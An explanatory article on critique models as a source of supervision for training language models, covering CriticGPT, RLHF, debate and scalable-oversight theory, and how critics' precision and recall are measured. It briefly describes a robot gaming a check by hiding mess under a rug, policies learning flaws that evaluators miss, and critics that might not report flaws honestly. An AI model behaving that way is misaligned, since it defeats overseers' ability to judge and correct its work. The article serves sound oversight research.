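# Critique models as a source of supervision for training other models

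## What a critique model is and how critiques reach training

A critique model, or critic, is a language model that takes a question and an answer and writes a critique, a text pointing out what is wrong with the answer. Companies train language models partly by having people or other models grade their answers, but graders miss flaws, and they miss more as answers get longer and more technical. Researchers hope that a written account of suspected flaws will improve the grading, and therefore the trained model. Work on critics is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks the supervisor cannot reliably evaluate alone.

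### A bug in one line of Python

OpenAI built a critic named CriticGPT, from a GPT-4 model, to review code. The report on it, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, contains a small example that is easy to follow all the way into training. A user of ChatGPT asks for a Python function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's answer was correct, and a contractor then edited it to plant a bug, so that the researchers would know in advance what a good critique ought to mention. The edited answer is this:

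```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The function `n_lists` has a bug that its initial output doesn't show. It multiplies a list, which in Python repeats references to the contents instead of copying them. `n_lists(3)` prints `[[], [], []]`, as the user wanted, but all three entries are the same list, so appending 5 to the first gives `[[5], [5], [5]]`. The correct version, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, creates a new list for each entry.

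The critique quotes the fragment `[[]] * n` and comments, "This creates multiple references to the same list." It adds that editing any element will change all of them. A grader who runs the function once and glances at the output will probably pass it, but one who has read the critique can check the claim with a two-line test.

A critique is only a claim that something is wrong, though. Another comment in the same illustration is that the name `n_lists` is not very descriptive, which is arguably true but doesn't help in deciding whether the code works. A critic can also allege a flaw that doesn't exist, which is called a false alarm.

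### How models learn from graders

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant model, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI hired 40 contractors as labellers, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The labellers then compared several machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second model, called the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, the model being trained, called the policy, wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards answers that score well.

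The reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. In the usual formulation, the probability that a labeller prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers either one is 50%. A two-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit labellers' actual choices. The policy is then trained to maximise its average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting model.

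Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model in place of human labellers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a feedback model receives a prompt, two answers and some written principles, and picks the answer that fits the principles better (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Its choices then serve as preference data, just as human choices would. A judge is a model that turns an answer into a verdict or score for use as reward. Unlike a reward model, it doesn't need to have been trained on human ratings; a general-purpose model with suitable instructions is enough.

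Neither procedure measures whether the code works. The reward model learns what labellers choose, so if they approve `[[]] * n`, it learns to score such code highly, and the policy learns to write more of it. Random mistakes in grading tend to average out over thousands of comparisons, but mistakes that most graders share do not. Reinforcement learning makes these worse because the policy moves towards whatever scores well, including code with undetected errors. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as aligned to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers". AI judges make systematic mistakes too. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training with feedback in words, warns that a model's systematic biases may grow when it both writes and judges the answers.

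### Three routes from a critique to the policy

By itself a critique changes nothing in the policy. Somebody, or some model, has to act on it.

Without a critique, a labeller comparing the faulty list function with a correct one might call it a tie, since both print the same thing. With the critique, the labeller appends to one entry, sees all of them change, and lowers the faulty function's rating. That rating enters the reward model's training data, and if the reward model generalises well, it will mark down similar code. OpenAI built CriticGPT for this use, but McAleese and colleagues studied the process only as far as the labeller. Training policies with and without critiques would have been expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better policy, while noting that this might not hold if critics introduce consistent biases of their own.

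A judge model can replace the human labeller. It takes in the question, the answer and the critique, and gives a lower score than it would have given without the critique. Developers can use the score directly as the reward. The judge is cheap enough to run on every answer the policy writes. But a labeller might have tried the code, and without that check, a critique that reports a nonexistent error can lower the reward of a correct answer without anyone noticing.

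The critique can also go back to the policy, which then writes a revised answer. Here the revision would use `[[] for _ in range(n)]`. Developers then train the policy on the original question paired with the revision, so that it learns to write the better answer on the first attempt. Constitutional AI includes a stage like this before it collects preference data. As Lambert describes it, the model checks its answer against a principle and rewrites it, repeats this with further principles, and the final version becomes a training example. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer variant, in which the policy with access to the critique acts as a teacher for the same policy without it and provides a training signal for each word.

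*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the uses of critiques in much the same way. Some work uses critiques to make the reward more accurate, some to prompt a rewrite, and some to help human annotators.

The routes differ in how much of the critique reaches the policy. A rating or score reduces the comment about shared references to a number, so the policy learns that the answer was bad but has to find out why through further attempts. A revision includes the correction itself. Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods along this scale, from those that keep the whole critique in the training data to those that keep only a single preference. They also warn that, with methods that keep the whole critique, a model trained to follow critiques may follow wrong ones too. If a critique reported a bug in the correct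 list function, for example, such a policy might rewrite working code.

### The other kind of critic

A critique model is easy to confuse with the "critic" in reinforcement learning, which is an older use of the word. In actor-critic methods, the actor is the policy, and the critic, also called the value network, predicts how much reward the policy can still expect. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines the value network for text as a network that takes a prompt and the part of the answer written so far and outputs one number, its estimate of the reward still to come. On the list function, it would produce a number at each token (a word or piece of a word), and the number might drop after `* n`, but the output would never mention references.

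A value network learns from rewards the grader has already assigned, and its estimates serve as a baseline that makes the policy's updates less noisy. It doesn't add new information about the answer's quality, whereas a critique can identify something the grader missed.

One project can include both a critique model and a value network. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that normally uses a value network. Hybrids also exist. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), the critic writes its estimate as a summary of what the policy will probably do next and how that will turn out.

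### Where the idea came from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" with the example of an office-cleaning robot. The owner wants an office that would still please someone after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under the rug. In this version, the person could judge the work but lacks the time. Later definitions describe a harder problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites one from 2022 in which the system may outperform its supervisors at most of the skills the task needs, which more inspection time would not solve.

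Three proposals from 2018 have AI systems help with their own supervision. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, the person combines the answers, and the model learns to produce the combined result directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two models argue before a human judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on easier tasks help a person evaluate the next model. Irving and colleagues also outlined a critique model, a system that gives answers and points out flaws in answers, and noted that an alleged flaw may itself be too hard for a person to judge.

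OpenAI trained the first critics for this purpose in 2022. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had labellers write critiques of machine-written summaries and trained models to imitate them. They also defined the inputs and outputs that later work kept. With Q for question, A for answer and C for critique, answering is Q → A, criticising is Q, A → C, and revising is Q, A, C → A. In one of their examples, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique is that the story is set in a video game, and the revision puts the kingdom inside Minecraft. Labellers who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers who did not. CriticGPT followed two years later and used reinforcement learning instead of imitation to train a critic of code rather than summaries.

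It is hard to tell from outside how much companies use these methods to train commercial models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, but Lambert writes that Anthropic uses Constitutional AI, which includes critique and revision, for its Claude models. These claims can both be true because Constitutional AI mostly has a model apply principles that people wrote and could apply themselves, while scalable oversight protocols are meant for tasks that people cannot judge unaided.

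### Stronger, equal and weaker critics

What a critic can contribute depends heavily on how its abilities compare with those of the policy.

If the critic is stronger than the model being trained, the arrangement resembles ordinary teaching. A large model reviews a small model's work, and the small model improves. A developer cannot train the best existing model this way, because no stronger model exists to review its work.

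A critic equal to the model it reviews is always available, since a model can review its own answers or those of a copy. Saunders and colleagues deliberately trained a single model both to answer and to criticise, so that the critic would be able to detect any mistake the answering side could. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT versions that McAleese and colleagues compared it with also started from the same saved model. A copy may miss the same mistakes as the original, but an equal critic can still be far better than the labeller it assists. In the tests by McAleese and colleagues, both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review the code.

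Critics weaker than the model they critique matter most in the long run, because people may one day have to oversee systems more capable than themselves and any model they trust. Jin and colleagues tested whether such a critic helps. Their weak model solved 24 of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and their strong model solved 43. When the strong model revised its answers using the weak model's critiques, it solved 45, a gain small enough that it could be luck. A different pair of models gained more on a test of following instructions, going from 62% to 72% at the first attempt. Neither comparison included a run in which the strong model revised its answers without a critique, so part of the gain may come from revision alone.

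Jin and colleagues argue that a weak critic could help a strong model without knowing the answer, because it can point out a missing condition or an unchecked boundary case and leave the strong model to revise the answer. In training, however, they kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, which requires an answer key or some other check that the weak critic cannot supply.

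## Why spotting a flaw might be easier to supervise than judging an answer

Many of the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for have no answer key. The case for using a critic on them rests on a claim about effort, that checking one reported flaw takes less skill and time than judging a whole answer. Saunders and colleagues call this a key assumption of their approach, and give the example that confirming a bug in code is easier than finding one. But the claim about effort isn't enough on its own. For critiques to improve a policy, five things have to be true:

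1. A bad answer has at least one flaw that a short text can describe.
2. The critic can find that flaw.
3. The critic reports the flaw once it has found it.
4. The evaluator, whether a labeller or a judge model, can check the report more easily than the whole answer.
5. All of this stays true after training has changed the policy.

Saunders and colleagues describe a case, which they call speculative, where supervising critiques would help. Suppose a security hole is common in software but nobody knows about it. Labellers would mark the vulnerable code as safe, and training would reinforce the mistake. A critic that had learned what sort of criticism people can confirm might still describe the hole. A programmer could then test the description, so people would be able to supervise code they could not have judged unaided.

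### One unsatisfied clause

The clearest example is 3-SAT, a standard puzzle in computer science. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three parts, and each part is a true-or-false variable or its negation. A clause is satisfied if at least one part is true. The solver has to choose values for the variables that satisfy every clause.

In an example from Saunders and colleagues, the formula has nine variables, and the proposed answer sets b, d, g and i to true and a, c, e, f and h to false. The critique consists of one clause that this answer fails to satisfy:

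(¬g ∨ f ∨ a)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The clause fails because f and a are false and g is true, which makes ¬g false. Since one clause fails, the whole answer fails. The evaluator only had to look up three values, and didn't need to know a correct answer, read the other clauses or trust the critic.

Saunders and colleagues chose their artificial tasks partly because critiques of them are easier to evaluate than answers, so the example shows that such tasks exist, but not that they are common. The example is also unusual because a single flaw is enough to make an answer wrong. In ordinary writing, a valid critique can be about something that hardly matters. When their best model criticised a summary of a speech about human rights, all five of its distinct critiques were about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals", and two proposed a wrong correction. A labeller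 who accepts the valid critiques learns that the summary is imperfect, but not whether it is better than another summary.

Some bad answers have no single flaw because they rest on many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues want the judge in a debate to treat one refuted point as enough to lose, even if the debater's other points stand. To make this rule fair to probabilistic arguments, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They add that people often judge such arguments badly and that the idea needs to be tested in experiments.

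### What a critic's silence is worth

A single valid critique proves that an answer has a flaw, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the answer is sound, because a sound answer has to withstand every possible critique.

When a 3-SAT answer is a choice of values, the difference between checking a flaw and judging the whole answer is easy to miss, because a patient evaluator can read all the clauses. The difference is clearer when the answer is "no choice of values satisfies this formula". If a critic offers a choice that works, the evaluator can confirm in moments that the answer is wrong. If the critic offers none, the evaluator knows very little, since a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible choices and nobody knows a method that rules them all out quickly in every case.

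The more often a critic misses flaws, the weaker the evidence that an answer is sound when the critic finds no flaw in it. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are flawed, and a critic raises no false alarms but catches only 18 of the 30. It finds no flaw in the other 82 answers, but 12 of those, about 15%, are flawed. If training then removes every flaw the critic can catch and nothing else changes, the critic will find no flaw in any of the 100 answers, though 12 will still be flawed.

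Training data can give the same label to a sound answer and to one whose flaw the labeller missed. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on such data, recording an answer as flawless if and only if the labeller wrote no critique of it.

An evaluator that has to confirm a solution is correct also tends to end up solving the problem itself. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions to problems with known answers. Each model wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect. The harder the problem, the more often the models rejected correct solutions. They tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution, and on hard problems their answer was often wrong. In the hard group, 39% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. The models' ability to catch wrong solutions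 was not consistently related to difficulty.

### The analogy with complexity theory

Saunders and colleagues support the argument with an analogy that Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018. It comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much computation they need. The analogy treats the person as a computer that can run only "polynomial-time" procedures, meaning roughly that the work doesn't grow too fast as the question gets longer. The models have unlimited computing power. Ways of supervising the models can then be compared by which questions they let the person answer correctly.

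In the formulas below, q is a question, x is an answer, y is a critique and H is the person's verdict. ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| What the person does | Formula | Complexity class | Corresponding training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | H(q) | P | Imitating people's answers |
| Judges an answer | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | RLHF |
| Judges a critique of an answer | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-step debate, or recursive reward modelling with one critic |

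P contains the problems that a polynomial-time procedure can solve, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check, such as 3-SAT. With critiques, the problem becomes whether there is an answer x such that the person rejects every critique y of it. The person only judges whether a given critique is valid and never evaluates x directly. The class of such problems, Σ₂P, contains NP and is probably larger, although nobody has proved even that NP is larger than P. Adding critiques of critiques reaches the next level of the polynomial hierarchy. Saunders and colleagues see no sign that training on people's own edits reaches beyond P, since an editor has to produce the better answer.

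*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little a person might have to check. In the game it analyses, Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow. If Bob accepts, Alice's result stands. If he points to a step, the judge looks only at that step and its inputs. For a calculation with s elementary steps, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. Most of those bits give the location of the step.

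Bob's silence can safely count as proof in that game because he never misses an error or withholds one. The theorem gives both sides unlimited computing power, and Bob wins by exposing errors. A real critic writes only a handful of critiques. Saunders and colleagues showed their labellers eight per summary, and finding all eight invalid doesn't show that no valid critique exists. The analogy therefore depends on premises 2 and 3, that the critic finds and reports the flaw, but provides no evidence for them.

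It also idealises the judge. H is a fixed procedure without fatigue or prejudice, whereas people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues think that if judges are good enough, only the models' abilities limit what debate can do, but they don't know whether people are good enough. Even a short criticism can be hard to check. In their example, a critic reports that a proof thousands of pages long first goes wrong at Lemma 23.8, and a judge who doesn't know what the words in the lemma mean needs much more argument to check this. They call their complexity results "analogies only", and treat the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie as something to test for each kind of task.

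In the original result, an honest debater might have to carry out an exponentially long computation to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents games that an honest debater can win using a feasible amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is, so a rater might see only a few sentences of a long legal contract. However, the models must be able to write out reasoning that people could have checked step by step, given enough time.

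### Why a model might catch its own mistakes

Saunders and colleagues argue that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, which would explain how a model can find flaws in an answer it wrote itself. To write a correct proof, a model has to find a complete sequence of valid steps while producing the text one token at a time, whereas to criticise the proof, it can look at the finished text and needs to find only one faulty step. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar argument about checking and generating chains of deductions.

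Something similar happens with plain facts, where there is no chain to follow. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. During training, the models learned to tell a right cure from a wrong one before they could name the cure. Further training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to name it much more than their ability to recognise it. A model might therefore write a wrong name and still reject it when checking the answer.

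The advantage has limits. When Davidson and colleagues updated a fact about a cure, the models named only the new cure but accepted both the old and new ones as correct. A model used as a critic could therefore approve an outdated answer that it would no longer give itself. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 recognised facts they couldn't recall mainly when those facts had middling coverage. They could neither recall nor recognise very obscure facts, and they could do both with well-known ones. Having a model review its own factual claims should therefore help most with facts that are neither very obscure nor well known.

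Besides recognising a wrong answer, a critic also has to write the critique, which is itself a kind of generation. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that models judge items they are shown more reliably than they list every acceptable item from scratch, where they leave some out without any sign of it. Listing every flaw in an answer looks more like listing items than judging them. Saunders and colleagues think criticising answers could be easier or harder than writing them. Most people find it easier to criticise a poor plot than to write a good story, but someone who smiles well for photographs may be unable to explain why another person's smile looks fake.

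### How the premises depend on the critic's strength

Zhou and colleagues also found that errors were harder to detect when a stronger model made them. On mathematics problems, a verifier based on Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones were more likely to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The models tested are well behind the current frontier, and the verifiers gave verdicts instead of critiques for someone else to read, but the pattern held across mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in words.

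A critic stronger than the policy should therefore be able to find flaws, and to keep finding them as the policy improves. The assumptions most likely to fail are that the critic reports flaws honestly and that the evaluator can check them. If the critic is also far more capable than the person reading its critiques, the reader may be unable to tell a real flaw from a well-argued false alarm.

When the critic is about as capable as the policy, the main worry is that it may miss the flaws, since a copy of the policy may share its blind spots. The critic might keep pace with the policy during training if developers update both together. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but that their ability to criticise their own summaries grew faster. They see no strong reason to think this is a fundamental trend, and don't know whether it would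 hold if reinforcement learning were applied to both writing and criticising.

When the critic is weaker, its ability to find flaws suffers most, and finding them gets harder as training leaves the policy with subtler errors. The evaluator's check of the critique suffers least, because people can usually follow what a weak critic writes. Making a weak critic somewhat stronger may not help much where help is most needed. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, verifiers that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions, but on hard mathematics problems their accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

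### Tasks where checking is no easier

Saunders and colleagues concede that for some questions, such as how to solve climate change, no form of assistance will be easier to evaluate than the answer itself. A critic might object that a proposed carbon tax would cost too much. Checking even this short objection requires an economic forecast, which depends on how much damage climate change will do, so the evaluator has to return to the original subject.

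Jan Leike, a co-author of that paper, answered the general objection in a later essay, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), arguing that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. Leike's most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, yet two committees reviewing the same papers agreed on 77% of decisions. But the conference rejects about three quarters of submissions, so two committees choosing at random at that rate would already agree about 62% of the time.

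Leike also lists exceptions, where evaluating something is harder than producing it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and shoppers cannot assess a nutritional supplement without a laboratory. The exception that matters most for critics is work designed to deceive. If evaluators won't run a piece of code because it might be malicious, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw hidden in it. Training could make ordinary tasks more like this, since it rewards answers whose flaws evaluators fail to confirm.

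Leike has two replies for these hard cases. The first is that supervision only needs to work for research on AI alignment, since AI systems could then help find better methods for other tasks. The second is that a critic can point out missing evidence even when it cannot show that an answer is wrong. Leike takes an example from an existing objection to debate, which is that an honest debater may find some false claims very hard to refute. If a program relies on a number being prime and the model offers no proof, the evaluators reject the program. This puts the burden of proof on the answer, which is sensible because a critic's failure to find a flaw doesn't prove the answer correct. But it also discards correct work that the model cannot justify, and Leike accepts that this loss could be substantial.

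In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues dispute the first reply, arguing that alignment research itself includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Errors would go undetected even if no model were trying to deceive anyone. If they are right, a critic for alignment research would face the climate problem in the field where Leike most needs evaluation to be easy.

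### When people disagree about what counts as a flaw

The premises also depend on there being a fact about whether a critique is valid. In Irving and colleagues' example, two models debate where someone should go on holiday. One recommends Bali, and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Anyone can check that objection, but if the objection were that Bali is too hot, its validity would depend on who is travelling.

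When labellers have different tastes, every answer may have a critique that some labeller accepts, so in the complexity analogy no x holds up against every y. For example, if one labeller faults any news summary that omits the political background and another faults any that includes it, no summary can satisfy both. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers would have to specify how to resolve such disagreements. A critic cannot do this for them, and a policy trained on the pooled verdicts would learn whatever compromise the labelling process happened to produce.

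They do see two ways in which critics could help. First, a labeller could rank a list of possible criticisms by importance without having to think of them all, and developers could use the ranking to adapt a model to that person's preferences. Second, some disagreements may come from missing information rather than taste. One labeller may pass a text because they don't recognise a word in it as a slur, and a critique that explains the word could bring them to the same verdict as a colleague who knew it. Researchers could test this second idea by measuring whether labellers agree more often after reading critiques. The evidence so far is not encouraging, though it concerns a different comparison. Labellers in the summarisation project agreed about 75% of the time when ranking critiques, no more often than when ranking the summaries themselves.

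## Measuring how good a critic is

Researchers can test whether a critic reports flaws by giving it answers whose flaws they already know. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports, and precision is the share of its reported flaws that are real. Suppose a critic reviews the faulty list function and reports both the shared references and a crash that never happens. The shared references are the function's only bug, so recall is 100%. But one of the two reports is a false alarm, so precision is 50%.

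Precision and recall are each easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A critic can get perfect recall by objecting to everything, or high precision by reporting only blatant errors. The same model's precision and recall can also vary with its instructions or, in CriticGPT's case, with the settings of a search procedure.

Many studies count whole answers instead of individual flaws, and report a false-alarm rate, the share of sound answers that the critic faults. Standard statistical terms can have opposite meanings in different papers. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), a "false positive" is buggy code that the reviewer accepted, while in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which tests models on legal citations, it is a sound citation that the model flagged.

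Discrimination means telling good answers from bad ones, whether or not the critic can explain the difference. Helpfulness is how much a critique improves the resulting verdict or revision. A critic can discriminate well without writing helpful critiques. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, had 12 models review modules written in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but identified the actual bug in only 41%. A score based on verdicts alone would also give it credit for modules it called buggy without identifying the bug.

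### One thousand answers

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed, and a critic flags 80 of these along with 180 of the 900 sound ones. Its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 20%, but its precision is only 31%, because 180 of its 260 alarms are false. The developer could ignore the critic, act on every alarm, or have someone check each one. In the last row below, the checker upholds 90% of the true alarms and rejects 90% of the false ones.

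| What the developer does | Flawed answers passed | Sound answers rejected | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Rejects every answer the critic flags | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Rejects an answer only if the checker upholds the alarm | 28 | 18 | 46 |

Acting on every alarm the critic raises leads to twice as many errors as using no critic. When a checker reviews the alarms first, the same critic cuts errors by more than half. Of the 28 flawed answers that still pass, the critic missed 20, and the checker wrongly dismissed the alarms on the other 8.

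In general, let p be the share of answers that are flawed, r the critic's recall and f its false-alarm rate. Obeying the critic gives fewer wrong labels than accepting everything when

p · r > (1 − p) · f,

which is the same as saying that precision is above 50%. If a checker upholds true alarms with probability u and false ones with probability v, the condition becomes p · r · u > (1 − p) · f · v. For the critic above, a checker who is equally accurate on both kinds of alarm has to be right more than 69% of the time.

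How good a critic needs to be depends on the flaw rate and the checker. If 300 of the 1,000 answers were flawed, following this critic's verdicts would still produce 200 wrong labels, but accepting every answer would produce 300, so the critic would be useful. As training improves the policy, flaws become rarer, and a critic that improved the labels at the start can begin to make them worse even though the critic itself hasn't changed.

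Davidson and colleagues build the same correction into their measure of fact-checking. If 10% of the proposed facts are wrong, a checker has to be more than 90% accurate to be useful, because accepting every fact already gives 90%. Their measure and the table both give the two kinds of mistake equal weight, but a developer worried about security holes might be willing to reject several sound programs to catch one bad one.

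### Current critics at realistic flaw rates

Mahmud's benchmark consists of 114 pairs of modules, one correct and one buggy, written to the same specification. The critic sees one module at a time and cannot run it. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Half the modules are buggy, which inflates precision, so the last column shows what precision would be at the same error rates if only a tenth were buggy.

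| Critic | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | Precision, 50% buggy | Precision, 10% buggy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 98% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 88% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 77% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 63% | 16% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash caught every flaw, but it raised so many false alarms that, at a 10% flaw rate, a developer who followed its verdicts would end up with more wrong labels than one who skipped the review.

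*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) gives similar figures for six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on short Python and Java programs. Each model gave a verdict, an explanation and a proposed fix. The models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs. The share of rejected programs that were actually correct would be 34.7% if 10% of all programs were buggy, and 12.1% if 30% were. Precision is above 50% in both cases, so these critics would improve the labels even without a checker.

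That conclusion depends on the correctness labels, however. Farrag first tested every program against the strongest public tests and kept those that behaved as labelled. By those labels, 59.2% of rejections at the 10% flaw rate would be of correct code, and obeying the critics would be worse than accepting everything. Farrag then examined the "correct" programs more closely and found 79 that failed on valid inputs. Many of the apparent false alarms had identified real defects. In one batch of 39 newly confirmed defects, a critic that rejected the program had already named the defect in 29. The corrected figures may slightly favor the critics, since Farrag searched mainly among programs they had rejected. Still, strong critics are hard to measure, because when they find defects that the tests missed, those findings count as errors until somebody checks them.

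Farrag also tried a coding agent running GPT-6.2 Astra, with permission to execute code. It accepted none of 157 buggy programs and rejected 26 of 143 that were marked correct in the first set of labels. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it ran commands, the agent replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so it never tested the fault it alleged, even though execution ought to settle such questions.

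Critics can also err towards acceptance. On hard mathematics in 2025, the weaker ones passed nearly everything. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B on single steps of proofs. The model's accuracies on correct and flawed steps had an average of 54% and a harmonic mean, which is lower when the two are unequal, of 18%. These figures imply that it was right about roughly 98% of the correct steps and 10% of the flawed ones. The same model rejected 41% of Mahmud's correct modules, so a false-alarm rate measured on one kind of work is a poor guide to the rate on another.

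### Generator-discriminator-critique gaps

Recall and precision compare a critic with an answer key. Saunders and colleagues instead compared a model's abilities to generate answers, discriminate between them and criticise them, to find out whether the model could put into words everything it could detect. An answer, a probability and a critique can't be compared directly, so the researchers used each ability to choose answers and then measured how good the chosen answers were.

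1. **Generation (G).** Take a single answer from the model. Its average quality is the baseline.
2. **Discrimination (D).** Take N answers to the same question. The model estimates the probability that each contains a flaw, and the answer with the lowest probability wins.
3. **Critique (C).** Take N answers again. The model writes a critique of each, a person judges whether the critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the least severe criticism wins.

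On artificial tasks such as 3-SAT, a program replaced the person. Choosing among answers to the same question prevents a model from gaining an advantage merely by recognising which questions are hard.

One of their measures of quality is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which labellers prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary one from the same model, with a tie counting as half. G is 50% by definition. D and C cannot exceed 1 − 1/(2N), which is 75% for N = 2, the value they mainly used. If the chosen answer is compared with the first of the two, a perfect chooser ties half the time by keeping that answer and wins the other half by switching to a better one, so its win rate is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾. A win rate of 60% is therefore two fifths of the possible gain over 50%.

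Choosing answers with the discriminator and choosing them with critiques both beat the baseline, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The discriminator chose better answers on summarisation and 3-SAT, while critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. On summarisation, the most realistic task, the discriminator's lead stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Saunders and colleagues took this to mean that even large models may have relevant knowledge they don't express in critiques.

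The gap can mislead in both directions. In the critique method, a model can guess that a digit is wrong, and the checking program discards the guess if it is mistaken. The discriminator gets no such help, which may explain the result on addition. On summarisation, Saunders and colleagues suggest that the discriminator might recognise a labeller's writing style and predict a flaw because that person's summaries tend to be flawed, without having found any flaw in the one at hand. A critique could not express this kind of evidence, and it would be undesirable if it did.

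The person made better choices when shown eight critiques of each answer instead of one, though apparently still not as good as the discriminator's. In a related test, the model had to pick an honest summary over a deliberately misleading one, using its own ratings of its critiques instead of a person's judgment. Its choices improved as it sampled more critiques, but the improvement seemed to level off before matching what the discriminator achieved directly.

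These results are four years old and come from models trained only by imitation. Later work mostly uses a different measure. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) takes the share of questions for which at least one of K answers is correct, and subtracts the share for which the verifier picks a correct one. A large gap on this measure is bad because it means the verifier often missed a correct answer, whereas a large gap between D and G in the 2022 work is good because it shows how much choosing between answers helped. Neither the later measure nor a verdict score tests whether the model can explain its choice.

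The closest recent evidence on that comes from checking the explanations behind correct verdicts. In Mahmud's audit, 94% of correct "buggy" verdicts cited the real defect, and in Farrag's study 99.5% of explanations located it, according to model judges. So when current critics correctly flag a planted bug in a short program, they can nearly always name it. This doesn't settle the 2022 question, because both audits cover only flaws the critic reported. Saunders and colleagues read the model's probabilities directly, which could reveal signs of a flaw that were too weak or too vague to produce a critique.

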